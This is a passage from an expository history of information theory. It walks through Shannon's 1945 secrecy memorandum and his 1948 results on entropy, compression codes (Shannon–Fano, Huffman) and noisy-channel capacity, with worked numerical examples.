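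The enemy starts with probabilities for the possible messages. After intercepting a cryptogram, he can update them with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The updated probabilities are everything he knows about the message. Shannon noted in a footnote that this idea of knowledge differs from a common philosophical view of it as a set of propositions that are either true or false.

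One objection is that nobody can say exactly how probable a given message is. Shannon conceded that this raises difficult questions, but replied that only extreme errors in these probabilities matter much, because the theory uses logarithms. In the published version he added a case where the probabilities would mean almost nothing, an intercepted message between Martian invaders.

### Perfect secrecy

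A system has perfect secrecy if intercepting a cryptogram never changes the enemy's probabilities for the messages:

P(M given E) = P(M), for every message M and every cryptogram E

For example, a general might send either "yes" or "no". Key A turns yes into 0 and no into 1, and key B does the reverse. The enemy thinks beforehand that yes has a probability of 0.8. If both keys are equally likely, the probability that the general sends yes and it becomes 0 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability that he sends no and it becomes 0 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Given a 0, the probability of yes is 0.4/0.5, which is still 0.8. But if the general uses key A three times out of four, the figures become 0.6 and 0.05, and the probability of yes rises to 0.92, so the enemy has learned something, although he still can't be sure.

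Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose there are n messages. Any one key must turn them into n different cryptograms, or the receiver could not tell them apart. So there are at least n cryptograms.
2. Every message must be able to produce each of these cryptograms. If some message could not produce a particular cryptogram, the enemy would rule that message out on seeing it, and the probabilities would have changed.
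3. Take one message. It must be able to turn into n different cryptograms, and each key turns it into only one. So there are at least n keys.

The minimum is achievable. The messages, keys and cryptograms are each numbered from 0 to n − 1. The sender chooses a key at random, adds its number to the message's number, and subtracts n if the sum is n or more. The result is the number of the cryptogram. SIGSALY applied this rule to each speech level, with n = 6.

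The theorem explains why SIGSALY needed so many records. With any cipher that is perfectly secret whatever the probabilities of the messages, the sender of a long message must deliver a secret key about as long as the message. Shannon found that the key can be shorter if the statistics of the messages are fixed and known, because the sender can compress the text before enciphering it and then needs only enough key for the compressed version. Shannon recommended perfect systems for correspondence between the highest commanders, or where only a few messages are possible.

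### Equivocation

Most ciphers reuse a short key, so the enemy gradually learns more about the message. Shannon used the term "equivocation" for the uncertainty about the message or the key that remains after the enemy has seen the cryptogram. He measured it by applying H, the same formula he used for information, to the enemy's revised probabilities. He described the difference between the two terms as one of point of view, with "information" stressing the freedom of the person choosing and "equivocation" the uncertainty of the person trying to find out what was chosen.

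Shannon worked through an example with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter forward by the same number of places in the alphabet and so has 26 keys. He picked the letters "creas", from "increases", at random from a book. For each number of intercepted letters, he listed the 26 possible decipherments and calculated their probabilities from tables of letter combinations. After three letters, four decipherments were still reasonably likely. After four letters there were two, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.43, and after five there was only one.

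| Letters intercepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation in this example (digits) | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Shannon's general formula (digits) | 1.41 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

A single interception can leave the enemy more uncertain than before. Suppose a headquarters sends "hold" nine times in ten and "retreat" otherwise. Nine times in ten, its clerk uses a key that turns "hold" into 0 and "retreat" into 1, and otherwise he uses a key that does the reverse. At first, the enemy's uncertainty about the message is 0.47 bits. If he intercepts a 1, it is equally likely to be "retreat" with the usual key or "hold" with the unusual one, so his uncertainty rises to one bit. But this happens only 18 times in 100, and the other 82 times he intercepts a 0, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1 bits. His average uncertainty after an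 interception is therefore 0.26 bits, lower than at the start. Shannon proved that the average uncertainty about the key never increases as the enemy intercepts more text. He saw the ability to prove such results as a point in favour of his measure, since nobody expects more evidence to leave them worse off on average.

### How much text a codebreaker needs

Shannon next asked how many letters the enemy must intercept before only one solution makes sense. The answer depends on the redundancy of the language, the extent to which its texts are longer than they need to be. He measured redundancy per letter as D, the largest possible H per letter minus the actual H. For the 26 letters of English, the largest possible H is log₁₀ 26, or 1.41 digits. Shannon put D at about 0.7 digits, so roughly half of English text is redundant.

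One of his arguments for this figure came from codebreaking. In a "running key" cipher, the sender adds an English text from a book, letter by letter, to an English message. Codebreakers can usually recover both texts. One sequence of letters can therefore carry two English texts of the same length, so English must be at least 50 per cent redundant.

The calculation for the number of letters goes as follows. There are 10^(1.41N) possible sequences of N letters, and only a fraction of them, about 10^(−DN), read as reasonable English. Deciphering with a wrong key gives something close to a random sequence, so it passes as English with that probability. If the logarithm of the number of keys is K, there are 10^K keys to try, and the expected number of wrong keys that give reasonable text is about

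10^(K − DN)

This number falls to one when N = K/D, a length Shannon called the unicity distance. The wrong decipherments of a real cipher are not distributed quite at random, so he calculated it for an idealised "random cipher" and argued that complicated ciphers behave much like it.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet has a fixed substitute, for instance X for A and G for B. The key is a rearrangement of the alphabet, and there are 26! of them (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1). In the introduction to the memorandum, Shannon gave log₁₀ 26! as about 20, divided by 0.7 and arrived at about 30 letters. The logarithm is wrong. As Diffie (2015) points out in his *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, the correct value is about 27. More exactly it is 26.6, and the formula then gives

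26.6 / 0.7 = 38 letters

For a cryptogram of 30 letters, the expected number of false keys that give reasonable text is less than one using the wrong figure and about 400,000 using the right one.

Yet people can solve such puzzles with about 30 letters, because a short text does not use the whole key. A passage of 27 letters typically contains only about 14 different ones, so the 12! ways of assigning substitutes to the other 12 all give the same message. The logarithm of 12! is 8.7, so the part of the key in use is only 26.6 − 8.7 = 17.9 digits. Dividing by 0.7 gives about 26 letters. In the body of the memorandum, Shannon made a similar correction with a key size of 26.3 digits and got about 27. He reported that with 30 letters there is nearly always a unique solution, and that with 22 it is usually easy to find several. The introduction came close to the observed figure only because two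 errors, the wrong logarithm and the neglect of unused key, roughly cancelled.

The formula also gives a test for doubtful decipherments, such as the hidden messages by Francis Bacon that enthusiasts had claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays. Shannon wrote that a solution is trustworthy if the proposed system and key make sense of a text much longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if the text is about that length or shorter. A language without redundancy would make even simple substitution unbreakable, because every key would give an equally reasonable message. Shannon therefore advised leaving out vowels, or compressing the text in some other way, before enciphering it.

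A unique solution may still take too much work to find. Shannon calculated that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need about three million million years to break a simple substitution by trial and error. Codebreakers solve these ciphers by hand because each clue rules out many keys at once. A test that divides the remaining keys into two equally likely halves yields one alternative of information, and about 90 such tests would single out one of 26! keys. Counting letter frequencies in a 200-letter cryptogram eliminates far more keys than one such test, reducing their number by a factor of about a million million.

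### Did information theory begin with cryptography?

Because the memorandum was secret, the public met Shannon's ideas in reverse order. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* appeared in 1948, and *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a revised version of the work on ciphers, followed in October 1949. In the later paper, Shannon called cryptography an interesting application of communication theory. Its new introduction still gave the logarithm of 26! as about 20.

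Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, thinks that Shannon developed information theory in support of cryptography and that the order of publication has misled people about this. The 1945 memorandum contains everything in the 1949 paper and much of the 1948 one, and its opening pages introduce H as a tool for studying ciphers. In a footnote there, Shannon promises to develop the results properly in a "forthcoming memorandum on the transmission of information". Diffie admits that he neglected the 1945 memorandum for thirty years because at first glance it looked like the 1948 paper with cipher examples added. A memorandum that Nyquist wrote in May 1944, on how the redundancy of language affects enciphering, lends Diffie's view some support.

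The information theorist Sergio Verdú argues that Shannon began earlier, citing interviews with Shannon and work he did as a student at MIT. Shannon also told Pierce that he had been working towards information theory as early as 1940, when he was a research fellow at Princeton and not yet on Bell's permanent staff. Shannon's recollections date from decades later, and a start in 1940 could mean anything from a vague plan to a worked-out measure of information.

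The memorandum is better evidence, and it weakens the stronger form of Diffie's claim. On its first page about H, Shannon wrote that such quantities appear both in the memorandum and in the study of the transmission of information. Later he justified a result about perfect secrecy by the methods used in "the 'Information' paper", as if that paper already existed in some form. The footnote reads naturally as a reference to a parallel project whose results he was borrowing. Diffie is right that cryptography gave Shannon the occasion for his first long account of the theory, and probably also the idea of equivocation in its first precise form, but it does not follow that cryptography was the reason he started.

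### What the memorandum lacks

By September 1945 Shannon had worked out a large part of his 1948 theory. In the memorandum he described information sources as random processes, derived H from three assumptions about how to measure choice, and stated how far a text can be compressed, with a small worked code as an example. He also used a version of mutual information. He defined the "solving power" of a codebreaker's clue, such as a letter count, as the uncertainty about the key minus the average uncertainty that remains once the clue is known. In his calculation for the random cipher, he averaged over decipherments chosen at random, much as he averaged over random codes in 1948.

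Shannon's memorandum does not include channel capacity, the greatest rate at which messages can be sent reliably over a noisy line, or any theorem about noisy lines. In 1949 Shannon called the enemy's problem closely related to communication in the presence of noise. An enemy without the key is in much the same position as someone at the end of a bad telephone line, since in both cases a random disturbance has altered the message. But a cipher designer wants the disturbance to do as much damage as possible, while a telephone engineer wants to choose signals that survive it. Shannon assumed that cryptograms reach the intended receiver without errors, and discussed transmission errors mainly as a practical drawback of complicated ciphers, in which one wrong letter can spoil many others.

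## Shannon 1948: information sources, entropy and compression

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon restated the engineers' problem as reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another point. The equipment has to work for every message that might be selected, whatever it means, so Shannon set meaning aside on the first page, as Hartley had done.

### The five parts of a communication system

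Shannon's diagram shows five parts in a row:

information source → transmitter → channel → receiver → destination

The information source produces the message, which may be a sequence of letters, a sound that changes over time, or, in colour television, three patterns of brightness that change together. The transmitter turns the message into a signal that suits the channel. In a telephone it only converts air pressure into a proportional current, while in pulse-code modulation it samples the current, rounds the samples and encodes them. The channel carries the signal, and noise disturbs it on the way. Shannon's diagram shows the noise source as a separate box. The receiver normally reverses what the transmitter did and delivers the message to the destination, which is a person or a machine.

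Words per minute, the old measure of a telegraph line, depended on the line, the code book and the customers' habits all at once. In the diagram, the customers' habits belong to the source, the code book belongs to the transmitter and receiver, and the line is the channel. An engineer can therefore work out separately how much the source produces and how much the line can carry. The telegraph company cannot change what its customers write and has usually already paid for the line, so the transmitter and receiver are the parts it can still design.

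The engineer's job ends once the receiver has rebuilt the telegram, whether or not the reader at the destination understands it. But the destination still affects the design, because a listener who does not notice small errors in speech will accept an approximate copy.

### Why the source has to be random

Hartley counted the symbols available at each selection and treated them all alike. Shannon modelled the source as a random process, like the urns described earlier. Pierce calls this idea central to Shannon's work. Price (1984), who interviewed Shannon, called it the conceptual breakthrough, but Shannon replied that he did not think it was that difficult. He would start with the simplest source, a tossed coin, and ask whether the results are easier to send if the coin is loaded.

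They are easier to send, and the reason shows why Hartley's approach could not lead to a theory of compression. The railway signal box, which reports "clear" nine times out of ten like a loaded coin, can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of 1,000 reports. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 strings of binary digits shorter than 1,000 digits, so no code can shorten every sequence. A code can only shorten some sequences and lengthen others. Without probabilities, an engineer cannot tell whether a code will shorten sequences on average.

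### Entropy

Shannon measured the uncertainty of a choice with the formula from his 1945 memorandum:

H = −Σ p log p

Shannon now called H the entropy of the set of probabilities. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. An outcome with probability p contributes log(1/p), which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a probability of 1/8, and H is the average of these contributions, weighted by probability. If n outcomes are equally likely, each contributes log n, so H equals log n, which is Hartley's measure. Any inequality between the probabilities lowers H below this value.

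The name "entropy" comes from statistical mechanics, where the same expression measures the disorder of a physical system. In a popular story, the mathematician John von Neumann told Shannon to call his measure entropy because nobody would understand the word, so Shannon would win every argument. Shannon told Price he was quite sure this had not happened.

To make the formula plausible, Shannon listed three conditions that any measure of choice should meet:

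1. It is continuous, so a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in H.
2. If all the outcomes are equally likely, H increases with the number of outcomes.
3. If a choice takes place in two successive stages, the original H is the weighted sum of the values of H for the separate choices.

Shannon illustrated the third condition with three outcomes whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them directly, or first toss a fair coin between the first outcome and the other two. If the coin picks the other two, a second choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 settles the matter. This second choice happens only half the time, so it has a weight of 1/2:

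H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

The left side is 1.459 bits. On the right, the coin toss gives 1 bit and the second choice gives half of 0.918 bits, for the same total.

This condition excludes some reasonable-looking measures of uncertainty. One example is the probability that two independent draws give different outcomes, which is 1 − Σp². It is continuous and increases with the number of equally likely outcomes. But in Shannon's example it gives 0.61 for the direct choice and 0.72 for the choice in two stages, so the amount of uncertainty would depend on how someone described the choice.

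Shannon's Theorem 2 states that the only measure that meets all three conditions is

H = −K Σ p log p

where K is a positive constant that sets the size of the unit. The proof begins with equal probabilities. A choice from 8 equally likely outcomes is the same as three successive choices between 2, so by the third condition it must have three times the H. In general, the value for sᵐ outcomes is m times the value for s. Only a multiple of the logarithm behaves like this and also increases steadily with the number of outcomes.

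Unequal probabilities follow from equal ones. Take six balls, of which three are red, two are white and one is blue, and draw one at random. The draw is a choice from six equally likely outcomes, so with base-2 logarithms and K = 1 its H is log 6, or 2.585 bits. It is also a choice of colour, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, followed by a choice among the balls of that colour:

log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1

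The last three terms add up to 1.126 bits, which leaves 1.459 for the colour choice, as before. The same method works for any probabilities that are fractions, and continuity extends the result to all others. Shannon added that his theory did not need this theorem, and that the definition's real justification would be its consequences.

### The entropy of a source with memory

If the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the previous one, the uncertainty changes from symbol to symbol. Shannon defined the entropy of such a source as the average uncertainty about the next symbol, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In his three-letter language, the next letter has an entropy of 0.72 bits after an A, 1 bit after a B and 1.36 bits after a C. Of every 27 letters, 9 are As, 16 are Bs and 2 are Cs, so the average is

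(9 × 0.72 + 16 × 1 + 2 × 1.36) / 27 = 0.93 bits per letter

Hartley's measure gives log 3, or 1.58 bits per letter. Using letter frequencies alone lowers this to 1.25 bits, and taking the previous letter into account lowers it to 0.93. The redundancy of the language, one minus the ratio of 0.93 to 1.58, is about 41 per cent.

Shannon assumed that the source is ergodic, meaning that averages along one long message equal averages over all possible messages. The three-letter language is ergodic. An office would not be ergodic if it tossed a coin on its first day to choose between English and German and then sent only that language, because any long message would have the letter frequencies of one language rather than the average of the two.

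### Nearly all long messages are equally likely

Shannon's main result about sources follows from counting letters. Suppose a source chooses each symbol independently, and the symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. A long message of N symbols will very probably contain the first symbol about p₁N times, the second about p₂N times, and so on. The probability of the whole message is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so it is roughly

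p = p₁^(p₁N) × p₂^(p₂N) × …

Taking logarithms gives

log p = N(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) = −NH

and therefore p is about 2^(−HN). Nearly every message that the source actually produces has roughly these letter counts, and so roughly this probability. Since the probabilities of these messages add up to almost one, there must be about 2^(HN) of them. Information theorists now call them typical sequences.

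The signal box has an entropy of 0.469 bits per report. In a million reports, about 100,000 will be "blocked", and the chance that the number differs from this by more than 1,000 is less than one in a thousand. Each sequence within that range has a probability between about 2^(−466,000) and 2^(−472,000), so there are roughly 2^(469,000) of them. They are a minute fraction of the 2^(1,000,000) possible sequences, but together they have nearly all the probability. The true count may differ from 2^(469,000) by a very large factor, but the exponent is accurate to within one per cent, and the exponent determines how many digits a code needs.

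The most likely sequence, a million reports of "clear", is not typical. Its probability is about 2^(−152,000), far higher than that of any typical sequence, but it is only one sequence, so a signalman would almost certainly never see it. Sequences with far fewer blocked reports than usual are individually more likely than typical ones but too few to have much total probability, while those with far more are numerous but individually too unlikely.

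Shannon's Theorem 3 makes the idea exact. Choose any two small numbers, ε and δ. If N is large enough, all sequences of N symbols fall into two groups. The first has a total probability of less than ε. Every sequence in the second has a probability p that satisfies

|log(1/p)/N − H| < δ

For a source with memory, the proof counts pairs of consecutive symbols instead of single symbols. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to all ergodic sources.

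Theorem 4 concerns how many sequences of length N a designer has to provide for. Starting with the most likely, the designer collects sequences until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 50 per cent or 99.9 per cent. The higher level requires more sequences, but as N grows, the logarithm of their number divided by N approaches H at either level. For long sequences, the number of bits needed per symbol therefore hardly depends on the level chosen.

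### The limit on compression

To relate sources to lines, Shannon needed a measure of what a line can carry. For a line without noise, he defined the capacity C as

C = log N(T) / T, in the limit of large T

where N(T) is the number of different signals that fit into a time T. A teletype line that sends n characters per second, each from a set of 32, has a capacity of 5n bits per second. Morse signals are harder to count because they differ in length. Shannon allowed two time units for a dot and four for a dash, including the gap after each, three more for the space between letters and six for the space between words. The number of possible signals then grows by a factor of about 1.45 with each unit of time, and the capacity is the logarithm of that, 0.539 bits per unit.

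Theorem 9, the noiseless coding theorem, applies to a source with an entropy of H bits per symbol and a line with a capacity of C bits per second. Some code can send the source's symbols at an average rate arbitrarily close to C/H symbols per second, but no code can exceed that rate.

The first half of the proof uses typical sequences:

1. The engineer collects the source's output into blocks of N symbols. About 2^(HN) of the possible blocks are typical.
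2. In T seconds, the line offers about 2^(CT) different signals. If T is slightly more than HN/C, there are enough to give each typical block its own signal.
3. The other blocks are rare, but the system must still handle them. Shannon reserved one spare signal to mark the beginning and end of a longer code for these blocks. The longer code takes more time, but as N increases the line needs it so seldom that the average hardly changes.
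4. The line therefore sends N symbols in about HN/C seconds, or C/H symbols per second.

The second half, the converse, is that no faster rate is possible. The receiver has to recover the message, so different messages need different signals, and encoding therefore leaves the entropy per second unchanged. A source that produces r symbols per second supplies the line with rH bits per second. The entropy of the signals cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals, which grows by C bits per second, so r can be at most C/H.

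For the signal box, the smallest average that any code can reach is 0.469 binary digits per report, and this limit is sharp. Suppose an engineer tries to send a million reports with 400,000 digits, or 0.4 per report. Fewer than 2^(400,001) strings are that length or shorter, and each typical sequence of reports has a probability of less than 2^(−465,000). Even if every string stood for a typical sequence, the chance that the actual sequence had its own string would be negligible.

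Shannon told Price that at Princeton in 1940 and 1941 he had used the p log p measure to obtain results on coding for noiseless lines. This claim is more definite than the account of an early start he gave Pierce.

### Codes that reach the limit, or nearly

Shannon gave a second proof of the first half by constructing a code. He listed the messages in order of decreasing probability. For each one, he added up the probabilities of all the messages before it, wrote the sum as a binary fraction, and kept the first m digits after the point, where m is log₂(1/p) rounded up to a whole number and p is the message's probability. Likely messages therefore get shorter codes than unlikely ones.

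Shannon's example has four letters, which the source chooses independently:

| Letter | Probability | Sum of earlier probabilities | Sum in binary | Digits kept | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.000 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.100 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0.110 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.111 | 3 | 111 |

The entropy is

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 7/4 bits per letter

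The same sum gives the code's average length, which is exactly 7/4 digits per letter, and no code can average fewer. Hartley's measure would give 2 digits per letter. On the Morse line, which has a capacity of 0.539 bits per unit of time, the best possible code for this source would average about 3.25 units of time per letter.

The receiver does not need spaces between the letters, because no letter's code is the beginning of another's. For example, 0110100111 can only be read as 0, 110, 10, 0, 111, which is ACBAD. Codes with this property are now called prefix codes. In the encoded text, 0 and 1 are equally common and each digit is independent of the others, so the text cannot be compressed further.

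Because every probability in the example is a power of one half, the code reaches the limit exactly. Otherwise log₂(1/p) is not a whole number, and rounding it up can add almost one digit per message. For pairs of reports from the signal box, with probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, Shannon's rule gives codes of 1, 4, 4 and 7 digits. The average is 1.60 digits per pair, compared with an entropy of 0.94 and the 1.29 digits of the signalman's code. Encoding N symbols together spreads the excess across them, keeping it below 1/N of a digit per symbol. But the transmitter has to wait for all N symbols before sending anything, so efficient codes bring long delays.

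Robert Fano of MIT independently found a similar method. *The Transmission of Information* (Fano, 1949) also lists the messages in order of probability, but then divides the list into two groups with total probabilities as nearly equal as possible. The first digit of the code shows which group a message is in. Dividing each group in the same way gives the second digit, and so on until each group contains one message. For the four pairs of reports, this gives the signalman's code. Shannon considered the two methods substantially the same. For long blocks both approach the entropy, but for short ones Fano's can be clearly better. Engineers often call either method Shannon–Fano coding.

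All of these codes depend on estimated probabilities. Fano showed that moderate errors in the estimates lengthen the encoded messages only slightly. If the engineer believes the track is clear 80 per cent of the time when the true figure is 90, a code designed for long blocks will need about 0.52 digits per report instead of 0.47. The receiver will still recover every report.

A designer may also ignore some statistics on purpose. Shannon's extreme case was a machine that calculates the digits of π. Its output has zero entropy and needs no channel, because a second machine at the other end could calculate the same digits. If a second machine is impractical, the designer can treat the digits as random and provide log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits for each digit.

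### Huffman's optimal code

Fano's method sometimes leaves it unclear where to divide the list. Fano found no general rule for such cases and advised only that the divisions be reasonable. The problem arises with an alphabet that Moitra (2024) uses as an example in *Huffman Codes*. Its six letters, a to f, have probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.18, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.10. In order of probability, the list begins with a (0.40) and e (0.20). Dividing it after a gives groups of 0.40 and 0.60, and dividing it after e gives 0.60 and 0.40, which is just as uneven. If the remaining divisions are as even as possible, the first choice leads to an average of 2.32 digits per letter and the second to 2.34.

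By December 1951 David Huffman, a graduate student at MIT, had found a method that always gives the shortest average length. He published it in 1952. Huffman's *A method for the construction of minimum-redundancy codes* (reprinted in 2006) cites both Shannon's paper and Fano's report. Fano had started with the whole list and divided it. Huffman started with the two least likely letters and joined them. In Moitra's example, the steps are:

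1. Join b (0.05) and d (0.07) into a single symbol with a probability of 0.12.
2. The two least likely symbols are now f (0.10) and the pair bd (0.12). Join them to make 0.22.
3. Join c (0.18) and e (0.20) to make 0.38.
4. Join the groups of 0.22 and 0.38 to make 0.60.
5. Join this group to a (0.40), which completes the tree.

Each join is a fork in the tree, with one branch labelled 0 and the other 1. Reading the labels from the last join back to each letter gives 0 for a, 100 for f, 1010 for b, 1011 for d, 110 for c and 111 for e. The code averages 2.32 digits per letter, while the entropy is about 2.26.

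The proof that no prefix code does better begins with the least likely letter. In some best code, this letter has one of the longest codewords, because swapping its codeword with a longer one never increases the average length. Another codeword must differ from this one only in the last digit, or that digit could be dropped. By the same swapping argument, that codeword can belong to the second least likely letter. The two letters can therefore be merged into one symbol without losing optimality, which leaves the same problem with one fewer letter.

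Moitra also shows that the average length of a Huffman code is between H and H + 1. Encoding k letters as one block reduces the possible loss to 1/k of a digit per letter, but the code table grows exponentially with k. For the six-letter alphabet, blocks of ten letters need a table with about 60 million entries. Longer blocks also do not always reduce the number of digits needed per symbol. For a source with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, Fano's method needs 0.905 digits per symbol with blocks of two, 0.909 with blocks of three and 0.895 with blocks of four. The limit is about 0.88.

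Thomas Cover, writing in Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues' *Claude Elwood Shannon*, describes two later methods that avoid the huge table. Arithmetic coding represents the whole message as a point between 0 and 1, using cumulative probabilities much as Shannon's second proof did. Lempel–Ziv compression records the phrases that have already occurred and describes each new phrase by referring to an earlier one, so it does not require the probabilities in advance. The ZIP and JPEG formats still commonly use Huffman codes as their last step, so Cover goes too far when he writes that these methods have replaced Huffman coding in practice.

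## Shannon 1948: noisy channels and the capacity theorem

The limit of C/H symbols per second applies to a line without noise. The obvious way to protect a message on a noisy line is to repeat it. Suppose a line gets one binary digit in a hundred wrong. If the operator sends each digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the vote is wrong about three times in 10,000. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. But the line now delivers only a third or a fifth as many digits per second, and making errors ever rarer this way would take more and more copies, pushing the rate toward zero.

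Shannon proved that a noisy line has a definite positive capacity unless its output is completely unrelated to its input. At any rate below that capacity, a good enough code can make errors as rare as desired without slowing transmission any further. He wrote that one would instead expect every method to keep slowing transmission as it made errors rarer. A noisy line would then have no definite capacity, only a different one for each error rate that the customer would accept.

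### Why the answer is not 990

In Shannon's example, a source sends 1,000 binary digits per second. Zeros and ones are equally likely and independent, so the source produces 1,000 bits of information per second. Noise reverses one digit in a hundred on average, at random. The line then delivers about 919 bits per second. Subtracting the roughly ten wrong digits per second would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong.

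That figure is too high because the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong. If the noise were so strong that each received digit was equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, whatever the operator sent, half the digits would still be right by chance, and subtracting errors would give 500 bits per second. But the line would carry no information, since the receiver could get as many digits right by tossing a coin.

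Shannon subtracted the equivocation instead, the quantity he had used in 1945 for a codebreaker's remaining uncertainty. Let X be the digit sent and Y the digit received. After receiving a 0, the receiver knows that the operator sent a 0 with probability 0.99 and a 1 with probability 0.01. The uncertainty is the same after a 1, so

H(X|Y) = −(0.99 log 0.99 + 0.01 log 0.01) = 0.081 bits per digit

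That makes 81 bits per second, so the line delivers 1,000 − 81 = 919. On the line with pure noise, the equivocation is one bit per digit, so the rate is zero. A line that reverses every digit has zero equivocation and delivers the full 1,000 bits per second, because the receiver can reverse the digits back. Subtracting errors would wrongly give this line a rate of zero.

Ten errors lose 81 bits because the receiver would have to be told where they are. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both what the operator sends and what arrives, and who reports the errors to the receiver over a second line. The report marks each digit "right" or "wrong", with "wrong" one time in a hundred. It is a source like the railway signal box, with an entropy of 0.081 bits per digit. By Shannon's Theorem 10, the second line can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if its capacity equals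 the equivocation, but not if its capacity is smaller.

### Mutual information and capacity

Shannon called the difference between entropy and equivocation the rate of transmission. Its modern name is mutual information, and it has three equivalent forms:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The first expression is the information sent minus the uncertainty that remains about it. The second is the information received minus the part that comes from noise. In the third, H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair, so the mutual information is the amount the two signals have in common.

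Mutual information depends on the sender as well as the line. An operator who sends only zeros conveys nothing, however good the line is. To get a number that describes the line alone, Shannon took the best case:

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)]

The maximum is over all sources that could feed the line. In the example, noise affects zeros and ones alike, so using them equally often achieves the maximum, and the capacity is 919 bits per second.

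The best frequency for each symbol is less obvious when some symbols are more reliable than others. One of Shannon's channels has three symbols. The first always arrives correctly, but noise sometimes turns the second into the third or the third into the second. If each of these two is changed one time in ten, an operator who sends all three symbols with equal frequency conveys 1.27 bits per symbol. The operator can reach the capacity of 1.29 bits by sending the first symbol 41 per cent of the time and each of the others a little under 30 per cent. If the second and third symbols become impossible to tell apart, they act as one symbol and the capacity falls to 1 bit.

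### Choosing a code at random

Theorem 11 concerns a source that produces H bits per second and a channel with capacity C. If H is no greater than C, some code can transmit the source's output with an error rate as low as desired. If H is greater than C, the equivocation cannot be less than H − C, but some code can bring it as close to H − C as desired.

To prove the first part, Shannon did not design a code. He calculated how well a randomly chosen one would do on average. On the line that reverses one digit in a hundred, an engineer who wants to send 900 bits per second can follow the argument with actual numbers:

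1. The engineer groups the message into blocks of 90,000 digits and sends each as a block of 100,000, which takes 100 seconds. There are 2^(90,000) possible messages. For each one, the engineer tosses a coin 100,000 times and writes down the result as its codeword. The receiver gets a copy of the list.
2. Noise reverses about 1,000 digits in a block. The chance that it reverses more than 1,200 is less than one in a hundred million. The codeword that the operator sent therefore almost certainly differs from the received block in at most 1,200 places. At most about 2^(9,380) sequences are that close to the received block, and these are its plausible causes.
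3. The receiver looks for a codeword among the plausible causes. Confusion arises only if a wrong codeword is there too. The engineer chose the wrong codewords by coin tosses that have nothing to do with this block, so each has a chance of 2^(9,380)/2^(100,000) of being among them. With 2^(90,000) codewords, the expected number of wrong ones is about 2^(−620), which is negligible.
4. This result is an average over all the codes that the coin tosses could have produced. They cannot all be worse than their average, so at least one code has an error probability of less than one in a hundred million per block.

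Shannon's general version has the same structure. In T seconds, with entropies measured per second, there are about 2^(T·H(X)) typical inputs, and each typical output has about 2^(T·H(X|Y)) plausible causes. If the code has 2^(TR) codewords, where R is the rate in bits per second, and the input statistics are those that achieve capacity, the expected number of wrong codewords among the plausible causes is about

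2^(TR) × 2^(T·H(X|Y)) / 2^(T·H(X)) = 2^(−T(C − R))

For any rate below capacity, this shrinks towards zero as T increases. The engineer can reduce errors by using longer blocks at the same rate. Repetition protects each digit separately, and no one can predict whether noise will corrupt a particular digit. Over 100,000 digits, the number of errors is almost certain to be close to 1,000, and a code can exploit that. Longer blocks increase the delay, because the receiver must wait for the whole block before decoding any of it.

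Shannon pointed out that he had proved more than he needed, namely that almost all codes are good. If the average error probability is one in a million, no more than one code in a thousand can have an error probability above one in a thousand. But a code chosen by coin tosses was impractical, because nobody could store or search a list of 2^(90,000) codewords, and the codewords had no pattern that would make the list unnecessary. Apart from trivial and limiting cases, Shannon knew of no explicit series of codes that approached capacity. He suspected that such codes were inherently hard to construct, since it is also hard to give an explicit construction for a sequence that looks random. Engineers needed decades to find practical codes that come close to capacity.

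### Rates above capacity

If the engineer tries to send 950 bits per second over the same line, around 2^(3,000) wrong codewords could plausibly have produced each received block. This shows that random codes fail above capacity, but it doesn't rule out a cleverer code. Proving that C is a true limit requires showing that every possible code fails above it.

Shannon gives a short argument that errors cannot become arbitrarily rare when a source supplies information faster than the channel's capacity C. Suppose the source supplies H(X) = C + a bits per second, and some code leaves an equivocation H(X|Y) of less than a. Then H(X) − H(X|Y) would be greater than C, which is by definition the largest value this difference can have. So the equivocation must be at least a. If errors were extremely rare, the receiver would have almost no uncertainty about the message, and the equivocation would be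 close to zero. The argument assumes several steps that later mathematicians had to prove.

Sending 1,000 bits per second over the 919-bit line leaves at least 81 bits of equivocation per second. Sending the digits without a code leaves exactly that much. The engineer could instead use a code to send 919 digits almost perfectly and drop the other 81, which the receiver would guess by tossing a coin. About 40 digits per second would then be wrong instead of ten, but the equivocation would be the same because the receiver would know which 81 digits were guesses.

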